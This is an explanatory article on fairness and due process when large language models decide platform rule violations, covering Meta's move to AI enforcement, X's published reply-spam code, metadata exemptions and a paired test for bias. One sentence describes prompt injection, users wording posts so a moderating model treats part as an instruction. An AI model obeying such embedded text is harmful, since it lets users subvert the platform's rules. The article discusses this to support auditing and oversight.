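# Fairness and due process when language models adjudicate platform rule violations

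## How language models came to decide rule violations

In content moderation, an online platform checks what people post against its rules and acts on the posts and accounts that break them. In each enforcement decision, the platform finds that a post or account broke a rule and sets a penalty. The milder penalties are a warning label and demotion, which means showing a post to fewer people without removing it. Users call demotion "shadow banning" when nobody tells them about it. The heavier penalties are removal, loss of advertising income and account suspension.

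Platforms first automated the detection of rule violations with keyword filters and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known forbidden files. Machine-learning classifiers came next, and people handled the cases the software could not settle. Platforms now also use large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict text from an enormous body of writing and can follow instructions in ordinary language. At Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, LLMs have taken over a large part of what human reviewers used to do. An LLM adjudicator is a model that reads a case and a written rule and returns a verdict, whether or not a person or other code reviews that verdict.

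### From a report to a penalty

A case begins when a classifier flags a new post or another user reports one. If the classifier's score is high enough, the platform removes the post at once, often before anybody has seen it. Doubtful cases go into a queue, where contractors' staff have traditionally done much of the reviewing. They spend an average of 10 to 30 seconds on each item, according to Huang (2024) in *Content Moderation by LLM*. When a reviewer finds a violation, the platform applies the penalty and notifies the user, who can usually appeal. Very few cases reach policy experts inside the company or, at Meta, the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that Meta created to rule on disputed decisions.

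An LLM can enter at almost any point on this route. Wisniak (2025), in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a primer for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, describes models that flag posts and explain the flag to a human reviewer, models that remove posts outright, and models that help sort genuine user reports from spurious ones. Models can also write the notice to the user or clear harmless posts out of the review queue, and Meta was already using them for the latter in 2024. The consequences of a mistake depend on the model's role. If a model only clears posts from the queue, a mistake leaves a violation up and the author loses nothing, whereas a model that removes posts can silence someone who broke no rule. Knowing that a platform "uses AI" or "keeps people involved" is therefore of little use without knowing which decisions take effect before a person has reviewed them.

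In an invented example, an account in Lagos with 400 followers posts "I will kill you if you spoil the ending", and another user reports the post as a threat. The platform's software might assemble the following record for the model.

| Field | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Rule | "Remove threats to kill or injure a person. Allow jokes and figures of speech." |
| Post | "I will kill you if you spoil the ending" |
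| Post it replies to | "Just finished the finale. Nobody is ready." |
| Report | One report, category "violent threat" |
| Classifier score | 0.91 for violence |
| Account location | Lagos, Nigeria |
| Profile text | "Film student. Two episodes behind on everything." |
| Follower count | 400 |
| Account age | Seven months |
| Badges | None |
| Past violations | One, for spam |

The last six rows are user metadata, which describe the account rather than the post. Almost everything needed to decide the case is in the post and the one it answers, which appear in earlier rows. The profile text helps this user because it suggests the post is about a television series. On another account, the same field might give a religion or an ethnic group. The follower count is irrelevant to whether the sentence is a joke, but nothing in the design of a language model prevents it from affecting the verdict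 once it is in the record.

### From labelled examples to written rules

Older classifiers learned a platform's rules only from labelled posts, without being given the text of the rules. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Spotify, describes the usual method. Policy staff write guidelines, human annotators use them to label thousands of posts, and engineers train a model to reproduce those labels. If the platform changes a rule, it has to label posts again and retrain the model, and relabelling the old data is often impractical.

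A platform using policy-as-prompt, a method named by Palla and colleagues, puts the text of a rule into the model's instructions and asks whether a given post breaks it. The platform can then change the rule by editing that text. Wisniak reports OpenAI's claim that moderation with GPT-4 cut the time a policy change takes from months to hours. OpenAI has since released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model with downloadable weights built for this use. A developer supplies a written policy, and the model returns a label with an explanation.

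Speed is the most obvious gain from using language models, but their use of context is probably the larger one for users. Huang attributes this to the models' training on far more kinds of writing than any labelled dataset contains, and to their architecture, which relates each word of an input to every other word, however far apart. A classifier that has learned to associate "I will kill you" with threats may flag the Lagos post on those four words. A language model that also receives "Just finished the finale" can read the sentence as a joke. It can also give the user a reason for its verdict, where a classifier gives only a score, though that reason may not be the true cause of the verdict.

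The same design brings risks that the older one lacked or had in a milder form. If one annotator misunderstands the rule, thousands of other labels in the dataset dilute the mistake. A prompt has no such redundancy, and Palla and colleagues tested how much its wording matters. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini sort 2,115 short playlist requests from users of a music platform, each labelled by moderators, into categories such as hate, self-harm and "not violating". They kept the meaning of the policy nearly constant and varied its form. A version with headings and bullet points gave the highest accuracy, and a wordy version gave the lowest.

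Their most troubling result is that two equally accurate prompts gave different verdicts on some of the same texts. One prompt changed only the punctuation of the original policy and the other tightened its phrasing. Their average accuracies over five runs were 0.7890 and 0.7897, a difference well within chance. Statisticians use the term predictive multiplicity when models or settings with the same overall score make mistakes on different cases. An engineer who looked only at the score would see no reason to prefer either prompt, yet the choice could decide whether a particular user's post stays up. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in its day, and current models may well be more consistent, but a platform should run the same comparison on its own rules before assuming so.

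The length of platform rules is a further difficulty. Most experiments give the model one rule, but a large platform's rules run to tens of thousands of words, and the model must first find the one that applies. Huang cites a study in which accuracy fell and costs rose when the prompt contained several policies.

A platform's rule is also rarely the only instruction a model receives. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) describe a "prompt stack" in which instructions from the company that built the model rank above those from the platform that rents it. A rule that looks absolute to its author is therefore subject to instructions the author does not control. Users can also interfere through prompt injection, which means writing a post so that the model treats part of it as an instruction. Neumann and colleagues conclude that a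 prompt cannot guarantee how a model will behave, and that models should only assist human decision-makers because models cannot answer for their decisions.

When a language model decides a case wrongly, it is hard to find out why. The policy may be badly phrased, the model may have misread it, or the two may have interacted unexpectedly. Palla and colleagues propose a "prompt genealogy", a log of every change to the prompt and the reason for it, much like version control for software. The log would let a person reviewing an appeal establish which version of the rule the model was given, which the platform needs to know to rerun the decision. It would not reveal the model's internal workings.

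Legal theorists distinguish rules, which fix the outcome in advance (a limit of 50 miles an hour), from standards, which leave it to whoever applies them (drive at a reasonable speed). Facebook gradually rewrote its hate speech policy from something like a standard into detailed rules, so that users could know what was allowed. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models enforce those rules as if they were standards, by adjusting to the context of each post. In effect, the model applies a vast number of tiny unwritten rules, which the paper calls "rules by the millions". This flexibility helps the Lagos user, but it also means that people can no longer predict exactly what will happen to them from the published rule, and keeping logs would not fix this.

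### How far the change has gone

Meta is the best-documented case. It tried using language models to detect hate speech as early as 2020, according to Huang. In February 2024 it disclosed that it was testing LLMs trained on its Community Standards, the rulebook for its platforms. By May 2025 it was saying that such models had begun to outperform humans "for select policy areas", as quoted in WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*.

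The general shift came on 19 March 2026. Meta (2026) announced that over "the next few years" it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps and rely less on outside vendors for enforcement. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) identified the new tools as built on large language models. Meta gave early test results with the announcement:

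- The systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.
- They found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes.
- User reports about impersonation of the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80 percent.
- The systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, where Meta had previously covered about 80 languages.

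The first three results concern fraud, solicitation and false identity. In such cases the system looks for a pattern of behaviour, and user metadata is legitimate evidence. In one of Meta's examples, the system recognised an account takeover from a login at a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. None of the published figures measures how well the models judge what a sentence means, as they must for threats, harassment and hate speech. Meta writes that the systems understand slang and niche subcultures, but gives no figure for this.

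Meta's companion page, *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), sets out which work stays with people. They write the policies, train and evaluate the models, and make the "most complex, high-impact decisions", such as the final decision on an appeal against a disabled account and reports to the police. Meta also promises to move to "AI-first enforcement" only where a model has consistently beaten the existing system in all its tests, with the company's most experienced reviewers as the benchmark. Users keep the right to appeal. If Meta disabled the Lagos user's account, a person would make the final decision on an appeal, but the page doesn't promise that a person would look at the case at any stage if Meta only removed or demoted the post.

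Three months later the Financial Times reported that language models had already taken over half of all human review requests at Meta, and that the company planned for them to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The claim came from four people familiar with the matter, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), which adds that human reviewers usually handle user appeals. The half refers to cases that would otherwise have gone to a person, not to all enforcement, most of which classifiers had automated long before.

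heise online describes the models as trained partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals, so they may have picked up any biases those reviewers had, along with their skill. Meta had used Google's Gemini for the work and told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark.

Meta's central evidence is that, on average, the models in its tests made 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10 percent more real violations. That is a real improvement if it holds up in daily use. But Meta's press statement includes no underlying error rate and no breakdown by language, country or type of rule, so the models could still do worse than people did for some group of users.

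One Meta insider told the Financial Times that the models still remove or shadow-ban harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The Guardian published similar complaints in November 2026. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises them: the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and users find it harder than before to get mistakes corrected. Some review teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, according to a passage quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026). Meta rejects the criticism and repeats its two averages. Neither side is neutral, since the anonymous staff are speaking during a period of layoffs and Meta expects to save billions of dollars a year, according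 to the Financial Times. Heer fairly adds that human moderation at this scale also has serious problems, including trauma among moderators.

Little public information exists about how platforms other than Meta use LLMs to moderate. In April 2025, Wisniak found hardly any information on which companies used them for this purpose. The primer cites a pilot that Google researchers ran in a working review queue, where the model supported human reviewers rather than replacing them. Their methods made 41.5 percent better use of the available reviewers and raised both precision (the share of flagged posts that break a rule) and recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that the system finds) by 9 to 11 percentage points. The Spotify researchers state that their experiment does not represent any production system.

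The Oversight Board has welcomed Meta's move with conditions. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (March 2026), its four co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, named benefits the Board had sought for years, such as fewer wrongful removals, better explanations and better service in neglected languages. They also warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and that bias, invented facts and fast-moving crises need safeguards. They asked for regular audits based on actual performance, independent oversight during the transition, and publication of Meta's test results across cultures and conflict zones.

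In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board announced a research project, opened on 1 October 2026, to produce guidance for the whole industry. The project will draw on confidential early access to Meta's new system. The Board also invited public comment on how to route cases, when to escalate them to a person, how appeals should work and how to audit the models. Until the Board reports, outsiders have no good way to test Meta's averages against its employees' complaints.

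### Fairness and due process

People who build or evaluate such a system need to consider its fairness as well as its average accuracy. Fairness here concerns who bears the errors. Huang gives the example of a system that is right 99.99 percent of the time but whose few mistakes fall mostly on racial minorities or LGBTQ users. In a billion decisions, it would make 100,000 errors, most of them affecting the people with the least reason to trust the platform.

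Due process concerns how the platform treats the person it penalises. The idea comes from the law of courts and public bodies, and it consists of notice of the decision, reasons for it, a hearing in which the person can answer, and review by somebody impartial. Platforms are private companies, and how far they owe any of this depends on local law. The EU's Digital Services Act makes much of it a legal duty. A platform can be fair without providing due process, or the reverse. If it removed jokes like the Lagos post at the same rate in every country and told nobody, its errors would be evenly spread, but its users would have no remedy.

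Huang argues more broadly that the legitimacy of a moderation system, meaning whether people have good reason to accept its power over them, matters more than its accuracy. The argument begins with the fact that the correct answers used to score a model are human judgments, on which people differ. Judges differ too, and at least one justice dissented in 26 of 43 free speech cases that the US Supreme Court decided over twenty years. Even where the answers are clear, a platform has to choose between removing more innocent posts and missing more harmful ones, and it cannot settle that choice with an accuracy score.

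Huang then separates easy cases from hard ones. In an easy case the answer is clear, and the user is owed a quick, correct decision. A case is hard when the facts are unclear, the rule is vague, two rules conflict, or following the letter of a rule would defeat its purpose. For example, "William is such a Cheesehead" is an affectionate remark to an American football fan but an old slur to a Dutch reader. Huang argues that people can accept losing a hard case if they have had real reasons and a real chance to take part. Huang would therefore have language models sort hard cases from easy ones, supply background and draft explanations, but would leave the hard decisions to human experts. Huang also thought LLMs were too slow and expensive to replace classifiers and ordinary reviewers in easy cases. Meta's rollout has made that objection outdated, at least for reviewers, but the argument from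 legitimacy does not depend on it.

The opposing view is that consistency and scale are themselves forms of fairness. Keydar and colleagues present the traditional argument that firm rules apply the same requirements to everyone and leave less room for an official's sympathies or politics. Meta similarly says its models help it apply human judgment more consistently across billions of posts. This view has considerable merit. Two tired contractors with 20 seconds each may well disagree about the Lagos post, so the outcome would depend on which of them reviewed it. A user whose language no reviewer reads gets neither protection from abuse nor a competent hearing. The great majority of cases are easy, and Huang's own test for those is whether decisions are correct and fast. A good model may meet that test better than a hurried person.

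The two views differ on the hard cases and on who decides which cases are hard. A model that sorts cases relies on its own confidence, and Huang cites findings that language models tend to be overconfident. If a model misreads the Lagos post as a threat with high confidence, it will classify the post as an easy case, and the human expert will never see it. The model's consistency then works against users, because it misreads Nigerian English in every queue at once, while a contractor who makes the same mistake does so in only one.

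Using one model with one prompt does not guarantee equal treatment either. In the Spotify experiment, verdicts changed with punctuation, which no user can see or contest. A uniform rule treats two people alike only if irrelevant differences between them do not affect the verdict. In the Lagos record, those differences would include the city and the 400 followers.

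## Tracing which user data reaches the decision

The city and follower count could still affect the outcome after being deleted from the record sent to the model, because the software around the model can still read them. User metadata can affect an enforcement decision at four points, and anyone checking a system for fairness needs a list of the fields used at each one.

| Point | How metadata can act there | Example |
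|---|---|---|
| Selection | Code chooses which posts the model examines | A forum checks posts by new members only |
| Input | The record sent to the model contains account data | The location and profile text appear beside the post |
| Override | Code or staff set the model's answer aside | A celebrity's post stays up until a senior reviewer has looked at it |
| Penalty | The same finding has different consequences | A third violation leads to suspension |

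User data can affect a decision without appearing in the prompt, which is easy to overlook. If a platform changes the location in the Lagos record and the verdict stays the same, that result covers only the model's input. Discourse, which makes forum software, documents an AI spam detector that selects posts by their authors' standing. By default, it scans posts only from members at trust level 1 or below, a rank near the bottom of the forum's scale, and it skips members who have posted more than a set number of times. It never scans posts by staff. If a newcomer and a long-standing member posted the same advertisement, the model would receive only the newcomer's, and testing the model alone would not reveal the difference.

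The list also has to include data the user never supplied. Platforms calculate reputation scores and predict users' interests. They also use facts about other people in a conversation, such as the follower count of the person a user is replying to.

### How X decides that a reply is spam

X, formerly Twitter, has a serious problem with spam in replies. It pays some users a share of its revenue, and Tech-ish (2026) reported that in March 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, shared data suggesting that these payments were ruining the reply sections. On 13 August 2026, X published much more of the code that controls how visible posts are in its "For You" feed. The release included the code that handles reply spam, which uses a language model to give verdicts and uses user metadata at several points around the model.

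The details come from one independent blogger, Clayton Bax, who described the code in Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled* and Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability*. By that account, the check for coordinated spam runs as follows:

1. Before any model runs, a filter decides whether to examine a reply. It drops the reply if the author of the thread's opening post has fewer than 1,000 followers. It also drops replies made directly to the opening post, replies by the bots Grok and Gork, and replies by accounts with a high internal reputation score or a grey badge. X gives grey badges to governments, officials and multilateral organisations.
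2. If the reply passes the filter, the code writes out the thread as a numbered series of posts and marks the opening post as one the model must never flag. It combines this with a system prompt, the standing instructions for the task, which X has not published.
3. The model returns the numbers of the posts it considers coordinated spam.
4. Three fixed checks can cancel the finding. The code discards it if the newest reply is not among the flagged posts, if the model flagged only one post, or if the author of the opening post had already replied to the suspected account earlier in the thread.
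5. If the finding survives, the code sets the ranking score of each flagged post to zero. It also applies a label, "RiskyHighVizReply", which can limit how far the post spreads.

Four pieces of metadata affect the result: the thread author's follower count, the replying account's reputation score and badge, and earlier contact between the two accounts. They do so outside the prompt, so an experimenter who varied only the prompt would not detect their effects.

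Step 1 uses the follower count of the account that made the opening post, not that of the person who could be penalized. If the Lagos student answered a comment under a post by an account with 1,100 followers, the filter would pass the reply to the model. If the account had 900 followers, this check would skip the same reply. The student's own 400 followers would make no difference. The check would also skip the joke about the finale if it answered the opening post directly.

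The code logs the reason for the follower threshold as "low_blast_radius", meaning that spam does less damage where few people will read it. Bax accepts this as sensible engineering, since computing power is limited, but points out that, as policy, it makes X's spam protection depend on how popular a conversation's host is, with the cut-off set in a source file rather than in a published rule.

X still appears to give small accounts some protection from spam. *Excluded to reduce gameability* goes too far in stating that the system does not police spam under their posts at all. *Demoted, but not labelled* limits that claim to one path through the code and describes a separate spam filter for threads in which neither party has more than 15,000 followers. A reply under an account with 900 followers could apparently still go through that filter. This may explain why Bessi (2026), in *xAI*, concluded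 the opposite from the May 2026 version of the code, that small accounts get more attention from the spam detector than large ones. Bessi based this on a spam task that logged extra detail on replies to accounts with under 1,000 followers. Extra logging is weak evidence of extra protection, though, and the two writers examined different parts of the system three months apart.

Two other sources support the outline of Bax's account. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the introduction to the May code, lists a service named Grox that detects spam and enforces policy. *x-algo*, a separate reading of the May code, describes a language model that scores replies under large accounts from 0 to 3, where a 0 leads to spam labels. Bax found the same scale in August. Neither source confirms the August thresholds or exemptions. Readers who plan to rely on these details can check them in the xai-org/x-algorithm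 repository at commit 47c1bcd, which Bax cites.

### A zero score without a label

Bax's most important finding is that when a post's author has a high reputation score or a grey badge, step 5 skips the label but not the demotion. The function that applies the label checks for these first and, if it finds either, records that it skipped the account and stops. The code that called the function still writes the zero ranking score.

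In the coordinated-spam check, the filter in step 1 skips an exempt account's own reply. But when someone else's reply triggers the check, the code penalises every flagged post in the thread, which can include an earlier post by an exempt account.

The other way is more direct. When the thread's author or the person being answered has more than 15,000 followers, X uses a different path, in which a version of Grok, xAI's language model, scores the reply from 0 to 3. That path has no exemption at the selection stage. If a health ministry replied under a popular account and the model scored the reply 0, the code would store the score but skip the label, whereas an ordinary user's reply would get both the score and the label.

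This gap turns an apparent privilege into a disadvantage, because the exempt account loses the only record of what happened to it. Bax's reading shows that the code writes the zero, but Bax did not measure how far a reply then falls or how often this happens. X could determine how often, because the code counts every skipped label and the reason for it. A builder can avoid the problem by having one function write both the penalty and its record, and any exemption should stop the penalty itself.

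### What "Under the Hood" tells a user

X released a tool called "Under the Hood" with the August code. In the announcement, quoted by Social Media Today, X said the tool was meant to let users check for themselves whether a platform is holding back their posts. The tool produces a file listing the labels X applied to a user's account and posts during the previous calendar month.

Roboin Blog's *I tried X's official shadowban checker* (2026) reproduces one of these files. The account published 383 posts in July 2026, and X labelled two of them (0.52 percent) "SPAM_HIGH_RECALL". According to the file, X hid those two posts from recommendations to people who did not follow the account. The account itself had no labels.

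That is more than X used to disclose, and the explanation of the effect is clear. But the file does not identify the two posts, so the user cannot reread them, work out what might have looked like spam or argue that the label was wrong. X generated the July report on 8 August, so a user whose post X hid on 1 July would have waited more than five weeks for even this much.

The file also lists labels but not ranking scores, so the tool would probably show nothing if an exempt account received a zero without a label. Bax had no access to the tool and infers this from the published code that serves labels.

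During the pilot, X offers the report only to a test group of accounts that are at least a year old and posted at least ten times in the previous month. The seven-month-old Lagos account would not qualify. New accounts have more reason than most to want such a report because systems like the Discourse detector concentrate on them.

X's help pages do not supply the missing information. *Our range of enforcement options* lists "downranking the post in replies" among its penalties. *About specific instances when a post’s reach may be limited* mentions signals such as whom a user follows and who has blocked or muted them, and says X never uses one signal in isolation. A version of that page from June 2026 mentions neither a follower threshold nor a badge exemption. The assurance about signals concerns ranking, so it does not strictly contradict the August code, but readers would be unlikely to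 guess from it that a single number can determine whether a model checks a reply for coordinated spam.

### What published code cannot show

X withheld the prompts from the August release because, according to a comment in the code, publishing them would make the system easier to game. The omission matters more in a policy-as-prompt system than it would have with an older classifier, because the prompt contains the working definition of the offence. Without it, a user can follow every step of the process and still not know what counts as coordinated spam.

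Spammers do adapt, so the worry is reasonable. But the Knight First Amendment Institute, discussing Twitter's first code release in 2023, argued that the risk of gaming does not in principle rule out transparency, since platforms can detect gaming and make their systems harder to game. X's choice to withhold the definition but publish the thresholds is also odd. A spammer can exploit the thresholds immediately, by replying under accounts with 900 followers or directly to opening posts, while an honest user would learn more from the definition. X could at least let an independent auditor read the prompts in confidence.

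The coordinated-spam check refers to a model from Gemma, Google's family of open models, but Bax could not determine which model runs in practice. The label data structure has fields that can restrict a label to certain countries or viewers, but Bax found nothing to show whether the reply-spam code uses them. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X's servers run the published code with the published settings.

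Bekavac and Mayer (2026) give the most systematic account of what an auditor can learn from published code. They examined the September 2025 version of X's older repository, twitter/the-algorithm, and did not analyse the newer one, which contains the reply-spam code. Such audits are rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 studies of algorithms, only one of which had inspected source code.

The older repository has about 615,000 lines, too many to read in full, so Bekavac and Mayer worked backwards. They used X's public statements to choose which parts to inspect, then started from the code that assembles the user's timeline and traced each decision back to the data and models behind it. At each step they checked whether the code serving the timeline could reach the component. They followed every signal to its source, or as far as the released code allowed, and placed each component in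 one of four tiers.

| Tier | What the release contains | Example from X |
|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The formula that scales an account's reputation score from 0 to 100 |
| II: parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values used in production | The factor that lowers posts from accounts the viewer does not follow |
| III: interface only | A call to an outside model or service | The component that attaches Grok's labels to a post |
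| IV: opaque | Only a name | An internal table of "evergreen" posts |

They found 13 dead ends, points where running code depends on something missing from the release. Ten of these fall in tiers III and IV. The missing pieces include the models that rank posts, the prompts behind Grok's labels and the process that assigns grey badges. The others are missing configuration values, such as the production values of 30 ranking weights.

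The check for unreachable code was useful because old pipelines left in the repository contained 36 references to parameters no longer defined there. Without the check, an auditor could have mistaken these for further dead-ends, or reported mechanisms that X had stopped using.

The audit also shows that a platform can keep using a piece of metadata after removing the explicit rule for it. In 2023, the code multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark, which anyone can buy, by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for other viewers. By 2025 those explicit boosts no longer ran, and the checkmark had become one of the inputs to a ranking model, which could raise or lower an author's score by an amount not given in the release. X had removed a rule that anyone could read and criticise, but it may have kept some of the effect. The same can happen when a platform replaces written moderation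 rules with a model that receives the whole account record.

In the older system, Grok, when switched on, attaches 13 annotations to each post, including labels for spam, low quality and political leaning. The release does not define these terms. According to a code comment, the political label is used only for metrics, and Bekavac and Mayer found no released code that uses it for ranking. They found code that can log how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts each identified viewer received, though this logging is off by default. An inventory of user metadata should therefore cover what a system infers and stores, even if the system does not act on it yet.

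Some of these gaps may since have closed. The August release includes the parameters that weight different ranking signals, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The gap around language models is harder to close. Bekavac and Mayer point out that even an auditor with the prompts and the model might get a different label by rerunning Grok on the same post. To reconstruct a decision later, a platform has to store the model's original output, the prompt version, and every metadata field that the surrounding code read.

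### The case for using metadata

It would be simpler to keep all metadata away from enforcement decisions, but there are good reasons to use some of it.

Reach affects how much harm a post does. A false cure for cancer posted by an account with five million followers can hurt more people than the same words posted to 400. In human rights law, reach can also affect whether speech is unlawful. The Rabat Plan of Action, a 2012 United Nations framework for judging incitement to hatred, includes the speaker's standing and the reach of the speech among its six factors. A platform with limited reviewing capacity can also easily justify starting with posts that many people will see.

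Account history is often the best evidence of spam. When a rule covers a pattern of behaviour, the history is part of the offence. For example, a single "Great point!" is a harmless reply, but two hundred copies in an hour from a two-day-old account are spam, and a model shown only one copy could not tell the difference.

The meaning of a word can depend on who says it and where. Some groups have reclaimed slurs that others use against them, so the same word can be an insult from an outsider and a term of affection from a member of the group. Slang also varies by country. A model without this information still has to assume something about the speaker, and it may default to the usage most common in its training text. Hiding users' locations from the model could therefore hurt the people this was meant to protect, if the model tends to misread their dialect.

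### The case against it

The fields that supply context can also reveal users' protected traits. Location can be a proxy for ethnicity, and profile text may state a protected trait outright. A field that the platform added to help a model understand slang may instead lead the model to judge similar posts differently depending on the author's group. Experiments are needed to determine whether current models do this.

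Reclaimed slurs are an especially awkward case because a platform that applies the exception by identity has to know or guess whether the speaker belongs to the group. People who have not stated their sexuality, perhaps because it would be dangerous where they live, would lose the exception, and anyone willing to lie in a profile could claim it. Deciding cases differently because of group membership is also disparate treatment, even when the platform means well. It is usually safer to judge the meaning from the conversation, for instance from whether the speaker is addressing a friend or attacking a stranger, and to let the user explain on appeal.

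Account history can lead a model to find a violation because of the user's record rather than the post. The Lagos student has one past violation, for spam, which has no bearing on whether a remark about a television series is a threat. Using past violations this way can also repeat earlier errors. If earlier systems wrongly penalised speakers of Nigerian English more often than others, a rule that gives less benefit of the doubt to accounts with past violations would carry that bias into later decisions, even without using location. Many courts restrict evidence of previous convictions at trial but consider it at sentencing. A platform can similarly withhold past violations from the model that decides whether a post broke a rule, and use them afterwards to set the penalty.

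Platforms can also favour users because of their status. Meta's cross-check programme, run by people rather than language models, is the best-studied example. The Wall Street Journal revealed in 2021 that Meta gave selected accounts extra human review before enforcing its rules against them. According to internal documents, the programme covered at least 5.8 million accounts in 2020. If the first check found a violation, an ordinary user's post came down at once, but a selected account's post could stay up until further reviewers had considered it.

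Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99 percent accuracy would have meant a million mistakes daily. Wrongly removing a major news organisation's post deprives many people of it. Extra checks for such accounts can prevent serious errors.

However, the Oversight Board concluded in its December 2022 opinion on cross-check that Meta had structured the programme mainly around business concerns, despite describing it as a protection for human rights. Reviews took more than five days on average, and posts that broke the rules could remain visible during that time, when they attracted the most attention. In one 2019 case, a famous footballer posted intimate images of a woman without her consent. The images stayed up for more than a day, and Meta did not impose its normal penalty of disabling the account. The Board also found that Meta had not tracked whether the extra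 review made its decisions more accurate.

The Board made 32 recommendations. It asked Meta to separate accounts whose speech matters to the public from accounts that matter to Meta's business, to publish the criteria for inclusion, and to hide apparently severe violations while review continued. In March 2023 Meta agreed to adopt 26 of them in full or in part, and promised to reduce the backlog that caused the delays. It refused to mark the protected accounts publicly, arguing that this could help people game the system. Meta had also opened a second route to extra review, and any user's post could qualify for it on grounds such as the sensitivity of its topic and its likely reach. That was an improvement, because a post could get extra review based on what was at stake in it as well as on who had written it.

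X's exemption for grey badges is stronger than Meta's cross-check in one respect. Cross-check delayed a penalty while people reviewed the post, but X's coordinated-spam check filters out an exempt account's replies without examining them. A hijacked government account could therefore post replies that this check would never select for review, although another spam check might catch them. However, X's exemption is in public code, whereas Meta's became public only through a leak.

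### A test for each field

Most of these objections are more about where the platform uses a field than whether it uses it. For example, it may be fair to order a queue by follower count but unfair to use that count to decide whether a sentence is a joke. A builder should therefore ask three questions about each field at each of the four points.

The first test is whether the field is relevant. The builder should be able to write one sentence connecting the field to the wording of the rule or to a stated purpose, such as checking the most widely seen posts first. "Verified accounts are more trustworthy" fails because rules against threats make no exception for trustworthy people.

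A relevant field may still be unnecessary. A less revealing substitute may work as well, such as a country instead of a city, or a count of identical replies instead of the account's full history. The builder can also run the system on the same cases with and without the field. If the field improves accuracy neither overall nor for the users it was meant to help, the builder should remove it. EU data protection law similarly allows an organisation to process only the personal data that its purpose requires.

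The platform's published rules should state which kinds of account data can affect a decision and at what point. The platform should also log the values used in each case so that a person handling an appeal can see them. It doesn't have to publish every threshold, but it should be able to show each one to an auditor.

The table applies the test to the Lagos record for one question, whether "I will kill you if you spoil the ending" is a threat.

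| Field | Relevant? | Necessary? | Disclosure and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account location | Possibly, as a clue to dialect | The country may help, the city does not | State that country can inform the reading of slang; use it only if tests show a benefit |
| Profile text | It supports the joke here | No, since the post being answered already makes the joke clear | Withhold it by default; let the user point to it on appeal |
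| Follower count | No | No | Keep it out of the prompt; if it affects the order of review, say so |
| Account age | No, though it may be for spam | No | Keep it for the spam rules and name it there |
| Badges | Rarely, as when an official threatens to use the powers of office | Only in such cases | Publish any exception together with the reason for it |
| Past violations | Not a spam violation; an earlier threat to the same person would be | Only violations that bear on this threat | Use the rest to set the penalty after the finding, and tell the user |

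X's reply-spam rules only partly pass the same test. The 1,000-follower threshold is relevant to the stated aim of focusing on posts with a wide audience. It is less clearly necessary, because X could rank replies by reach and check a random sample below the cut-off, which would also show how much spam the threshold lets through. The exemption for government badges is harder to justify. Officials may deserve protection from wrongful demotion, but a second review before the penalty would provide it without leaving their replies unexamined. X has disclosed both rules in its source code, but to inform people who can't read code, it would need to add them to the help page that already explains why a post's reach may be limited.

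## Testing whether user details change the verdict

A platform can test whether a field such as location changes its model's verdicts by submitting the same post with different values in that field. Labour economists have long tested employers in a similar way, by sending out identical job applications under different names and counting the replies. An LLM adjudicator is easier to test than an employer because it can judge the same post twice with no memory of the first time.

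### The paired test

The tester compares two copies of each case that differ in a single field:

1. Draw a large sample of real cases, with plenty of borderline ones, because a model will probably remove an obvious death threat whoever posted it.
2. Make two copies of each record and change one field. The post, the rule, the order of the fields and the model version stay the same. For the invented Lagos record, one copy might give the location as Lagos and the other as Leeds.
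3. Run each copy in a fresh session and record the verdict, along with the model's probability for "remove" if the provider exposes it.
4. Run the unchanged records again. Language models choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can produce different verdicts, and the tester needs to know how often.
5. Count the posts whose verdict changed, separately for each direction.

Suppose a platform runs 2,000 posts under locations A and B and gets these invented results.

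| | Kept under A | Removed under A |
|---|---|---|
| Kept under B | 1,580 | 40 |
| Removed under B | 80 | 300 |

The verdict changed for 120 posts, a flip rate of 6 percent. The model removed 340 posts under location A and 380 under location B, a net increase of 40 removals, or 2 percentage points.

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 120 posts whose verdict changed. If location had no systematic effect, each of these posts would be as likely to fall on one side as on the other, like a coin toss, and about 60 would land on each. The statistic measures the distance from that even split:

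(80 − 40)² / (80 + 40) = 1,600 / 120 = 13.3

A fair coin would produce a split this uneven about three times in 10,000 (p ≈ 0.0003). The 95 percent confidence interval for the net effect is about 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points.

The evidence of bias is that 80 posts came down only under location B and 40 only under location A. If 60 posts had gone each way, the flip rate would still be 6 percent, but users in both locations would lose the same number of posts. Random variation between runs doesn't favour either location, so it can't explain this gap, even if rerunning the unchanged records flipped 5 percent of verdicts. A tester who compared only the two flip rates would wrongly conclude that location hardly mattered.

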